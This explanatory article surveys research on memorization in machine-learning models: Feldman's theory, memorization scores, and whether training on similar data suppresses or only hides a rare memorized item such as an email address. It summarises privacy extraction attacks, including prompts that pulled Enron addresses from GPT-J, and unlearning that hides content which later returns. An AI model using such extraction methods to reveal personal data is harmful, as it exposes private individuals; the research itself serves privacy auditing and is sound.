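# Does Training on Nearby Data Suppress a Rare Memorized Behavior or Only Hide It?

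## Rare examples, nearby data, and the difference between suppressing and hiding

Machine-learning models can memorize their training data, meaning that they can reproduce particular items and not only the patterns those items share. This happens even with items that occur only once, such as an email address in a single document. Models can also memorize behavior, and a handful of examples of an odd way of responding may be enough to make a model respond that way later. A developer who wants to stop this can train a new model without the offending items, which is very expensive, or add similar data in the hope of displacing them. The added data may displace the memorized material, leave it in place but stop it from showing, or even make it appear more often, and a few ordinary test questions will not distinguish these outcomes.

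### An address that appears once

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In a classification task, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should give, such as "sparrow" for a photograph of a sparrow. A language model's labels come from the text itself. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next. This task is called next-token prediction. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of texts.

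Suppose that one training document contains this invented sentence: "For the pottery class, write to Ines Marlow at imarlow@kilnstreet.example." A model can learn most of the sentence from notices about other classes, but not the address, because nothing before it indicates the domain. In *TRAP*, a study of models fine-tuned on student essays and other sensitive records, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that real addresses and phone numbers have the same property. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) created almost exactly this situation in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They took real email addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, inserted each one once into Wikipedia passages, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL on the result. When they gave the model 25,000 snippets of random web text to continue,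 it produced some of the addresses.

The pottery sentence is a rare example, meaning that the training set holds few or no others like it. "Like it" needs a definition, and the usual one comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, which treats data as a mixture of subpopulations. A subpopulation is a group of examples similar enough that learning one helps predict the others. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background. If Kiln Street builds every address from an initial and a surname, its staff addresses form a subpopulation too, since two or three of them make Marlow's guessable. When Marlow's is the only one in the training set, it is a singleton. The groups need not match any category a person would name. They depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data, so nobody can simply read them off the texts. (Feldman's main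 theorem, that accuracy on data with many small subpopulations requires memorizing singletons, needs a section of its own.)

### The memorization score

Feldman also gave memorization a definition that anyone can, in principle, test by training models. For an example x:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 100 models are trained with the pottery sentence and 100 without it, and each is prompted with the sentence up to the word "at". If 70 of the first group complete it with Marlow's address and 2 of the second group do so by chance, the score is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its score is above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5. In practice, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and use them to estimate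 the scores of many examples at once.

For language models, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaced "correct" with the share of tokens in a document that the model predicts correctly. It also applied the same subtraction across two examples. The influence of x on another example is how much better models do on that example when x was in their training set. The memorization score is then the influence of x on itself, which some authors call self-influence.

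The second term matters most for interpreting the score. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may well occur in the training text, but the name is a stock placeholder, so a model could produce the sentence without having seen it. Using an easier-to-compute substitute for the score, they judged around 40% of the sequences in a public extraction challenge to be common text of this sort, although each sequence occurred only once in the training data.

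Extraction, by contrast, means getting a model to output a training text exactly or nearly. It concerns the output of one finished model, and it can overstate or understate what training put there. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured the overstatement by prompting the model OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training set and for about 1.8% of comparable passages that postdate its training data, which it cannot have memorized. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was text the model could predict without memorizing it. With 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so predictability accounted for a much smaller share. Extraction understated what Llama 3.1 70B had learned of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model gave 68.5% of the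 novel's text a higher probability than any passage reached in a comparable new book by the same author, but only 12.3% of the text would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

Membership inference reveals less than either. The attacker already has a text and guesses from the model's outputs whether it was in the training set. Someone who already knows Marlow's address might learn that the model trained on it, even if the model could never give a stranger the address. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the best such attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. Under normal training conditions, the attack scored a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its success on a given text showed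 no correlation with whether that text could be extracted. A failed membership attack is therefore poor evidence that an address is safe from extraction.

### Four kinds of added data

"Nearby" covers data that stands in quite different relations to the rare example.

| Kind of added data | Added text, for the pottery sentence | What it shares with the rare example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | "To join the pottery class, write to Ines Marlow at imarlow@kilnstreet.example." | Nearly everything, including the address |
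| Same subpopulation | "For deliveries, write to Tom Cole at tcole@kilnstreet.example." | The rule that produces the address |
| Contrasting example | "For the weaving class, write to the front desk." | Task and format, but no address |
| Unrelated data | A paragraph about glaciers | Neither task nor content |

A near-duplicate repeats the address. Other examples from the same subpopulation help the model learn it only if the address follows a rule and the model finds that rule. An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues shows how much this condition matters. They wrote synthetic files on job applicants, used an unstated rule to compute a "portal number" from details in each file, and trained models to give that number. With an easy rule, the models learned the rule within a few passes over the data and had memorized almost no individual numbers by the point where training would normally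 stop. With harder rules, they never found the pattern and instead associated each number with the applicant's name and ID. The files were identical in both cases, so looking alike is not enough to put two examples in the same subpopulation.

A developer can mix any of the four kinds into the original training set or train on it afterwards. Mixing in extra data can change how long training runs. In the same study, a small share of the examples asked for an applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit secret that a model could only memorize because it appeared nowhere in the file. The rest were ordinary questions about the same kind of file, similar to the contrasting examples in the table. When the secrets made up 1% of the mixture, models memorized them far more strongly than when they trained on the secrets alone. With the secrets alone, models had nothing to generalize from, and performance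 on unseen data peaked after a single pass. The ordinary questions kept that performance improving for several more passes, each of which exposed the models to the secrets again. The difference disappeared when the secrets made up 5 to 10% of the mixture. Anyone who claims that added data weakened or strengthened a rare example therefore has to report whether the number of passes stayed the same.

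### Three outcomes

Training on the new data may suppress the address. Here, "suppressed" means that the address is no more likely to appear, under any tested prompt or after brief further training, than in a model that never saw it. Further tests could always show that the address was not suppressed.

The address may instead be hidden, so that it is absent from ordinary tests but returns with a cue, more sampling or a little further training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those expansions. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted half. Internally, though, they still treated deleted and kept expansions as equivalent, and they could still make sense of deleted expansions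 in a prompt. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. The experiment shows that output can change long before the knowledge behind it does. It does not show that a singleton would persist in the same way, because the deleted rules had been common in the original training. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a related mechanism in models that have undergone unlearning, the deliberate removal of chosen content after training. Some neurons learn to keep the content out of the output while it remains stored in the model.

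In the third outcome, only the score falls. Suppose the developer adds ten near-duplicates of the pottery sentence. Models that saw the original now give the address 95% of the time, and models that saw only the near-duplicates give it 94% of the time. The score has dropped from 0.68 to 0.01, even though the address comes out more often than before. The formula correctly rates the original sentence as barely memorized, since removing it would barely change how often models give the address, but they still reveal where Ines Marlow lives. "A model that never saw it" must therefore mean one that saw neither the example nor its near-duplicates. Otherwise the comparison model leaks the address too, and the leak looks like suppression.

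### Tests that tell them apart

Ordinary prompts reveal the third outcome, because the address appears in the output. They are weak evidence for anything else, particularly when the tester uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) traced a case in which greedy decoding failed to extract a passage that Pythia 12B had memorized. It reproduced the first 36 tokens of the 50-token training passage, but the correct next token ranked second, so it chose a different one and the output never returned to the passage. When the model instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

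Testers can address this by sampling repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so at 16.2% a tester needs 17 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage. But more attempts also produce more lucky guesses. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route. Three models that had unlearned the news story did not give the answer, 669, under greedy decoding, but each gave it at least once in 64 samples, as did a model retrained without the story. A hit is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the tester knows how often a model that never saw the text gives the same answer.

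A cue is a feature of a prompt that resembles the context in which the rare example appeared during training. For Marlow's address, the strongest cue would be the exact words that preceded it, but much weaker cues can also work. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), an ablation study of such attacks, reports that 5,000 prompts consisting only of a blank email header produced 374 distinct Enron addresses from the model GPT-J-6B. The count includes only addresses verified against the training data, because a model asked to continue a line like "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address. A cue planted on purpose is called a trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never try it.

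The last test is brief further training, and the same edit can pass or fail it depending on what the training text contains. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports on a small model whose weights were edited to remove a secret. One training step on the secret restored it to a probability above 0.9, and the paper concludes that the edit had not removed it. That conclusion needs a comparison with a model that never saw the secret, because any model may learn a short string quickly. The published step counts compare edited models only with the unedited one, which took two steps. When the further training used background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.003 in the edited model for all fifty steps, and it also stayed near zero in a randomly initialized model.

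The more informative version of the test keeps the target out of the further training and runs the same steps on a model retrained without it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this setup, in which the retrained model should not recover the target, whereas unlearned models tend to. Even training on unrelated data can bring the target back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that when erased content returned after such training, the weights had moved mostly back along the path of the erasure. Recovery can also happen outside these tests. In the Enron experiment, Borkar and colleagues saw addresses disappear from the model's output and return at later checkpoints, after the model had trained on other text that shared fragments with them.

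## Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorization, and how more examples reduce it

Feldman points out that successful models typically get 95 to 100% of their training examples right, often while getting only 50 to 80% of unseen examples right. A gap that wide means that they memorized many of their training labels. Learning theory long treated memorization as a fault, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any training set, including its mistakes. The standard remedy is regularization, which penalizes complexity so that the model keeps only patterns that many examples share. Feldman argues that memorization helps because much of what a model has to predict is rare, and a single memorized example may be the only guide to a rare case. If so, a developer who adds data to displace a memorized example is working against accuracy, at least slightly. Feldman's theory quantifies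 how much accuracy is at stake, and later work quantifies how quickly extra data changes what a model has to store.

### A model of rare cases

In the simplest version of Feldman's setup, examples come from N subpopulations. Each subpopulation has one correct label and a frequency, which is the probability that a random example belongs to it. The learner receives n labeled examples and must then label a new one.

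The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is. It has only a list of possible values, called the prior. The setup assigns each subpopulation a random value from this list, then rescales the values so that they add up to 1. It draws the labels separately, so a subpopulation's label gives no information about its frequency. This section covers the case where a subpopulation's label is also hard to predict from the labels of the others. If the labels followed a simple rule, the learner could work out the missing ones and would not need to memorize anything.

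The prior is long-tailed when it contains a few common subpopulations and many rare ones whose combined share of the data is large. The standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Photograph collections with detailed human annotations have roughly this shape. A few object classes make up most of the pictures, and a few viewpoints make up most of the pictures within a class such as "bus".

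### What a missed singleton costs

Let opt be the lowest error on fresh examples that any learner could achieve on average in this world. It is not zero, because nobody can reliably label a subpopulation that never turned up in training. Feldman proved that every learning algorithm satisfies

err ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[number of singletons the trained model gets wrong]

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

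Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the expectations in τ₁ average over the frequencies that the prior allows. A subpopulation of frequency α supplies exactly one of the n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), because one example must come from it, the other n − 1 must not, and that one example can be in any of n positions. The denominator of τ₁ is the average of this probability without the factor n, and the numerator is the average of the same quantity multiplied by α. The factor n would cancel in the ratio, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once.

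τ₁ is also the expected error from mislabeling a singleton. If a model mislabels a subpopulation with frequency α, it misclassifies a fresh example from that subpopulation with probability α. The value of α is unknown, but its expected value is τ₁ when the subpopulation appears once in the training data. The proof mostly adds up these errors, with similar terms for subpopulations that appear two or more times.

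Feldman calculates this effect for a Zipf distribution with N = n = 50,000. About 17% of the examples, roughly 8,500, are then singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that memorizes no singletons still guesses one in ten correctly, so its excess error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15% in this setting, so not memorizing singletons raises the error by almost half.

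The theorem connects to the memorization score. For any training example, the chance that the model gets it wrong equals the chance that a model trained without it would, minus the score. When the label has ten equally likely values, a model trained without the example is wrong 90% of the time. If a technique keeps every score at or below 0.5, the trained model must still be wrong on at least 40% of such singletons. Regularization, model compression, and differential privacy, a form of training that limits how much any one example can change the result, can all impose such a cap on the score.

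Feldman also calculated that, with 5,000 Zipf subpopulations and ten classes, a limit of 0.5 adds about 3.5 percentage points of error when the learner has 10,000 examples and about 1.5 points when it has 50,000. The added error shrinks because more data leaves fewer subpopulations with a single example. But in a dataset that combines a well-sampled group with a smaller, poorly sampled one, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

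### Useful exceptions and useless outliers

Most singletons are not worth memorizing. In the 50,000-example case, only about one singleton in nine comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of 1/n or more, but these account for about 40% of the accuracy gained by memorizing singletons. The rest come from subpopulations so rare that the model may never see another example from them. A learner that could identify the singletons from the more frequent subpopulations would get much of the benefit with little memorization.

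A learner that has seen a subpopulation only once cannot tell whether its true frequency is 1/n or a thousandth of that. Feldman calls an example from the first kind of subpopulation atypical and one from the second an outlier. He gives an extreme case in which half the data comes from n/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n². A learner that knew which subpopulations were which could ignore the second half of the data and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. But if it knows only the prior and fits just half of its dataset, its accuracy ends up more than 13 percentage points below the best possible.

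The argument therefore depends on some subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. If every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, then every singleton is an outlier, and the learner can skip memorizing them all with almost no loss of accuracy. Long-tailed data meets the condition because it has subpopulations at every frequency.

The same reasoning applies to mislabeled examples. Suppose one notice misspells Marlow's address and twenty others give it correctly. An accurate model can use the twenty to recognize the mistake, so it has no reason to reproduce the misspelling and may do worse if it does. If the misspelled notice is the only one, the model has no evidence that it is wrong. The observed label is still the most probable one, so the best policy is to memorize it. Feldman's theorem for noisy labels multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a confidence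 margin, which is how much more likely the observed label is to be correct than the next most likely label. As long as that margin is substantial, the best learner memorizes singleton labels whether or not they are correct.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that this line of work lumps atypical examples together with noise. They worry that privacy methods designed to suppress noise also discard the examples on which fairness to small groups depends. They describe signals that might help separate the two, such as whether independently trained models agree about an example. This is a fair criticism of the setup, where subpopulations have no features and a learner has only counts to go on. Real examples do have features, so a real learner may be able to distinguish some atypical examples from noise,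 which the theorem assumes is impossible.

### From one example to its subpopulation

So far each subpopulation has been a single point that can recur exactly, but real photographs and sentences almost never recur. This is a problem for the theory because one could change any trained model's answers on only its training examples. The altered model would fit none of its training data and still be just as accurate on new examples.

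Feldman closes this gap by assuming that the model's predictions on a training example resemble its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation, an assumption called coupling. A number λ₁ between 0 and 1 measures the resemblance for singletons. The two distributions of predictions may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any outcome. If λ₁ is 1, whatever the model learned about the one example carries over to the whole group, while if λ₁ is 0, none of it has to. The penalty for missing a singleton becomes λ₁τ₁.

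A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has λ₁ = 1 if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers also have λ₁ close to 1 when the data has very many dimensions. The argument for deep networks is by analogy, since their final layers share some properties with both kinds of classifier. This argument is weakest for verbatim text. If a language model gives Marlow's address only after the exact words that preceded it in training, memorizing the address does not improve the model's accuracy elsewhere, so the theorem does not explain why the model memorized it.

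### What happens when training discourages memorization

The theory predicts that a model prevented from memorizing should do worst on rare cases. Feldman and Zhang later tested a closely related prediction by training with and without particular examples. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) intervened on memorization itself in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer trained to predict it. Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the layer can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images. In a normally trained image classifier, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The researchers then penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded.

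On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with a long tail of small classes, the penalized network could no longer correctly identify the classes that had few training images, as Feldman's theory predicts. On the full, well-sampled ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy on unseen images by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. The penalty stopped helping when the network was trained on small fractions of ImageNet, where the unpenalized network memorized more. Becker and colleagues suggest that a network that cannot memorize relies on features the class really shares when it has plenty of examples per class, but on coincidences when it has few.

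The gain on full ImageNet is consistent with the theorem, which compares learners with the best possible one and allows a real network to memorize too much. The gain does show that networks memorize some things that do not help them. When the researchers applied the penalty to the last layer, memorization fell there but rose in several earlier layers, so the experiment changed where the network kept information about individual images as well as how much it kept.

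### Memorized examples can combine

Feldman's theorem shows only that memorizing a singleton helps on its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that it can help beyond that subpopulation. They studied a linear model in which each example contains a few features, mostly common ones but occasionally one rare one, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the features. There are more features than examples, and training finds the smallest set of weights that fits the data.

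Common features appear often enough for the model to learn their weights. Most examples that contain a rare feature contain only one, so once the common weights are known, the rest of the output comes from the rare feature. A single example is then enough to determine its weight exactly, if the outputs contain no noise. Because the model adds features up, it can also handle an input that contains several rare features, even if no training example combined them. With noisy outputs, the extra error on such combinations grows in proportion to the noise and to the number of rare features.

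The researchers then tested this on small neural networks that had to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. Ten were unfamiliar characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each appearing only once in training. The test inputs contained two of these characters, a combination that never occurred in training. One network processed each image separately and added the results. Its test loss was 0.18 when it could memorize and 2.87 under strong weight decay, which regularizes a network by shrinking its weights, while its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a test loss of about 23 in both conditions, so memorization helped only when the architecture could use it.

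One weakness of the comparison is that strong weight decay may damage a network's ability to add as well as its memory for singletons. The test also reused the ten training images, so it measured whether the networks could recombine what they had memorized, not whether they could recognize a new drawing of the same character. Zhou and colleagues note that their theory covers only linear models, and that memorization can hurt composition when a rare feature is mislabeled or happens to coincide with something irrelevant. Still, the result means that a test for a rare behavior would have to cover a wider range of inputs, because what a model learned from one example may affect its answers to inputs that look quite unlike it.

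### From labels to whole examples

Feldman's theorem is about labels, but models also retain details that seem useless. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) found problems in which an accurate learner cannot avoid this.

In one of them, each example is a string of d bits. Each subpopulation fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and the other bits are random for each example. The learner must later recognize new members of each subpopulation. If it has seen two hundred members, it can easily find the positions where they all agree, but if it has seen only one, it can't tell which positions are fixed, so any bit it discards to save space may matter. To do nearly as well as possible, it must keep a constant fraction of all the nd bits in its dataset of n examples, and most of the bits it keeps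 are random. This holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model.

Brown and colleagues also recovered the stored noise in practice. They trained simple classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and attacked them using only the classifiers' outputs. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97% of the bits of each singleton.

The lower bound comes entirely from singletons, examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation, and more data removes singletons. If N subpopulations are equally common and the learner has N examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. With somewhat more than N log N examples, there are probably none, and the bound becomes trivial. This leaves open whether a second or a tenth example from the same subpopulation lets the learner forget the first, or whether the proof just no longer applies.

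### How fast the requirement falls

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, answered that question for several simple problems. Their learner sees n examples from one cluster, which represents a subpopulation, and must then decide whether a new example comes from that cluster or from a known background distribution.

They measure what the model retains by its excess memorization:

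excess memorization = I(model; training examples | θ)

Here θ is the true description of the cluster, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula measures how much the model would reveal about the particular training examples to an observer who already knew everything true of the cluster in general. If Kiln Street's rule for building addresses is part of θ, learning that rule doesn't count as excess memorization, but revealing which staff members' notices were in the training set does.

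The proof begins from the fact that a model can learn about a fresh example only through its training examples. Processing data cannot create information, so the model holds no more bits about the fresh example than about the training set. That ordinary data processing inequality is too weak to be useful here. When the fresh example and the training set are only loosely related, a strong version holds:

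I(model; fresh example) ≤ ρ × I(model; training examples)

with ρ well below 1. An accurate model needs some minimum amount of information about fresh examples. For an error rate of one third, the minimum is a third of a bit. Dividing by ρ gives the number of bits the model must hold about its training examples. The last step subtracts the part that is legitimate knowledge of θ, which Feldman and colleagues bound separately. What remains is of order 1/ρ.

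The main example uses Gaussian clusters, which are round clouds of points in d dimensions. The cluster's center is just far enough from the background's center that one example is enough to classify accurately. Two members of the cluster then have a correlation of about 1/√d in each coordinate. With d = 10,000, that is about 0.01, which is useless in any one coordinate but informative when added up over all of them. For Gaussians, ρ is the square of this correlation, so it is about 1/d for a single training example, and the model must store on the order of d bits. Averaging n examples cancels some of their noise, which raises ρ to about n/d and reduces the storage needed to about d/n bits.

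For the bit-string problem of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls much faster, to about d/2^(2n). Each further example rules out about half of the coin-flip positions that had agreed by chance, so the share of agreeing positions that really belong to the cluster roughly doubles. The signal is weak relative to the noise, so when the signal per position doubles, the learner needs only a quarter as many positions.

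For d = 10,000, the rates give these figures:

| Examples of the cluster (n) | Gaussian cluster: d/n | Bit-string cluster: d/2^(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,000 | about 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 0.01 |

These numbers leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how each requirement shrinks, not how many bits a particular model would hold. The last column needs more caution because the bit-string theorem applies only while n is small compared with the logarithm of d. The theorem's lower bound also subtracts a term of order √d log d, which at this size is larger than the entries for n = 5 and n = 10, so those two entries only illustrate the rate of decrease.

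Even so, the difference between the columns matters to anyone hoping to dilute a memorized example with similar ones. Nine more examples cut the requirement by a factor of ten in one problem and almost eliminate it in the other. How quickly the requirement falls depends on how clearly a few examples reveal the features that the group shares. A handful of examples is enough to find exact shared features, but when those features are faint tendencies spread over thousands of coordinates, the learner keeps needing the details of individual examples for a long time.

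The same holds for a dataset of many clusters, whose memorization requirements roughly add up. With k equally common clusters and about k log k examples, there are no singletons left and the older bound becomes trivial. But in the Gaussian case, a typical cluster with about log k examples still requires memorizing about d/log k bits, so removing every singleton from a dataset does not remove the need to memorize.

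### What the bounds leave open

These results establish the minimum an accurate learner must store, but not how much a network trained by gradient descent will store. Feldman and colleagues show that their Gaussian bound is nearly tight by describing an algorithm that averages the examples and keeps only about d/n coordinates of the average. Ordinary training has no step that discards the rest, so a network that sees a rare example first and nine similar ones later may well keep more of the first than it needs.

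This has a precedent in stochastic convex optimization, a well-studied family of learning problems. Feldman and colleagues mention that the known lower bound there falls as data is added, but natural algorithms with nearly the best accuracy still hold about d bits however much data they receive. Compression after training can sometimes help. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews work on the same problems and concludes that memorization can be unavoidable in a learner's direct output but avoidable after a suitable random compression of the model. So a lower requirement allows a developer to remove stored detail, but removing it takes a separate step.

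Feldman's theory allows a model to lose a particular rare example with little effect on overall accuracy. The added error it predicts from not memorizing is an average over thousands of singletons that the learner cannot tell apart. In the Zipf example, getting one particular singleton wrong adds an expected error of 0.47/50,000, or less than one mistake per 100,000 predictions. Unlike the learner, a developer who knows which example is unwanted can give up accuracy on that one subpopulation while keeping it everywhere else. When the subpopulation is a dangerous capability, the developer intends this loss of accuracy.

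### Storing less without losing the ability

Adding examples of the same subpopulation does not achieve that goal. In the Gaussian problem, going from one example to ten cuts the required storage from about 10,000 bits to about 1,000. A learner that stores only this minimum holds, on average, at most about 100 bits about each example, so an observer could learn very little from it about the first one. But the classifier still recognizes members of the cluster, including the first example, and the added data improves its estimate of the cluster's location.

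In a related problem from the same paper, each cluster has a hidden pattern of d bits, and each example is a very noisy copy of that pattern. With somewhat more than √d log d examples, a majority vote at each position recovers the pattern almost perfectly. Excess memorization then drops to nearly zero, because the model can consist of the pattern alone. Such a model retains what the examples had in common and essentially nothing specific to any one of them.

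Similarly, a model that has inferred Kiln Street's rule from other staff notices needs to store less about Marlow's notice, yet it gives Marlow's address more readily. The effect would be even clearer with a rare behavior, where more examples in other contexts would make the behavior more reliable and no single example necessary.

A developer would more naturally add contrasting examples, but the trade-off theory is almost no use for predicting their effect. Its learner is already given the background distribution and can generate unlimited negative examples from it. More negative examples therefore carry no information about the cluster, and an accurate learner would have to store just as much about the positive examples however many negative ones it received.

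## Measuring memorization and influence by training with and without an example

Feldman's theory gives averages over imagined datasets. It doesn't determine what a real network has stored about one example, or how that example's neighbors affect the result. Researchers could use the memorization score to find out, but computing it directly for every example in a dataset would take far too many training runs. They have reduced the computation in two main ways. One reuses each trained model for all the examples at once, and the other uses the gradients of a single model to estimate the difference between training with and without an example. Both can also measure how much one example influences another, which helps identify the neighbors a prediction depends on.

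### Reusing the same models for every example

Two training runs on identical data can disagree about a hard example, so a single pair of models reveals little. Estimating one example's score to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models trained without it, and the next example needs a fresh set. For 50,000 examples and an error below 0.1, the total runs into the millions. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, introduced an estimator that needs only about 1/σ² models altogether:

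1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing m of its n examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example x, average the accuracy on x of the models whose subset contained x, and subtract the average for the models whose subset did not. This is the memorization score.
4. For the influence of x on another example y, take the same two groups of models and compare their accuracy on y.

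Steps 3 and 4 need no further training, because every model was trained either with or without any given example. Larger subsets are closer to the full training set but leave fewer models trained without x. Feldman and Zhang used subsets of 70%, so of 2,000 models, about 1,400 are trained on any given example and 600 are not. Their bound on the mean squared error is roughly 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t), where t is the number of models. The typical error is therefore at most 0.05 with 2,000 models and 0.035 with 4,000.

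The estimator measures the effect of x while a random part of the other data is also missing, which matters when x has near-duplicates. Suppose x has k near-duplicates, and a model gets x right only if it was trained on x or at least one of them, and always does in that case. Removing only x from the full training set would change nothing, so the exact score is 0. In a 70% subset, all k near-duplicates are missing with probability of about 0.3^k, so the estimated score is about 0.3 with one near-duplicate and 0.09 with two. With 25% subsets, it would be about 0.75 with one and still 0.06 with ten. Scores for examples with near-duplicates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different subset sizes.

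### What image classifiers memorized

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images scored above 0.25, more than a third of the training set. Memorization was much less important on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labeling errors, as one would expect if a network cannot distinguish useful exceptions from useless ones.

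To test whether the memorized images were useful, Feldman and Zhang retrained the ImageNet models without them. Accuracy on unseen images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, against about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The gap is modest, but the memorized set includes mislabeled images, which should not help accuracy. Removing an image also removes any general patterns it could teach, so the comparison cannot show that memorizing the labels was what helped.

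The influence estimates come closer to showing that. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
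| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in the table depended on a single training image, which is consistent with the idea that each singleton supports its own small subpopulation. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 influenced test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop, so the removed images had helped almost none of the other test images.

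Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, an artifact of data collection. But more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of these were separate photographs of similar scenes. Some of the pairs are probably flukes, because picking the highest of a very large number of noisy estimates favors overestimates. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other.

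They also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 memorized images, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The frozen layers had been trained on every image and had learned to represent the unusual ones much like the rest of their class, so even models whose last layer was retrained without an image retained some information about it. A comparison model therefore has to be trained without the example in all its layers.

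### What language models memorized

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied the estimator to three collections of text: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles). For each collection, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of those documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. Separate groups of 96 models gave nearly the same ranking of the documents, so 400 models were more than enough.

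Unconventional text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, flattened tables and documents that mix languages. News reports of specific events scored next highest. Templated text, such as a series of articles about stock options that differ mainly in the company and the price, scored low because models could predict it well without having seen that particular example. The most difficult documents also scored low, because models predicted them badly even after training on them.

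Scores rose with the number of passes over the data. Over 60 passes, about 59% of the RealNews documents had steadily rising scores, and no document's score fell meaningfully, but 85% of documents never scored above 0.2. Much of this growth came after accuracy on unseen text started to fall, at about five passes, and developers of large models normally avoid training that long.

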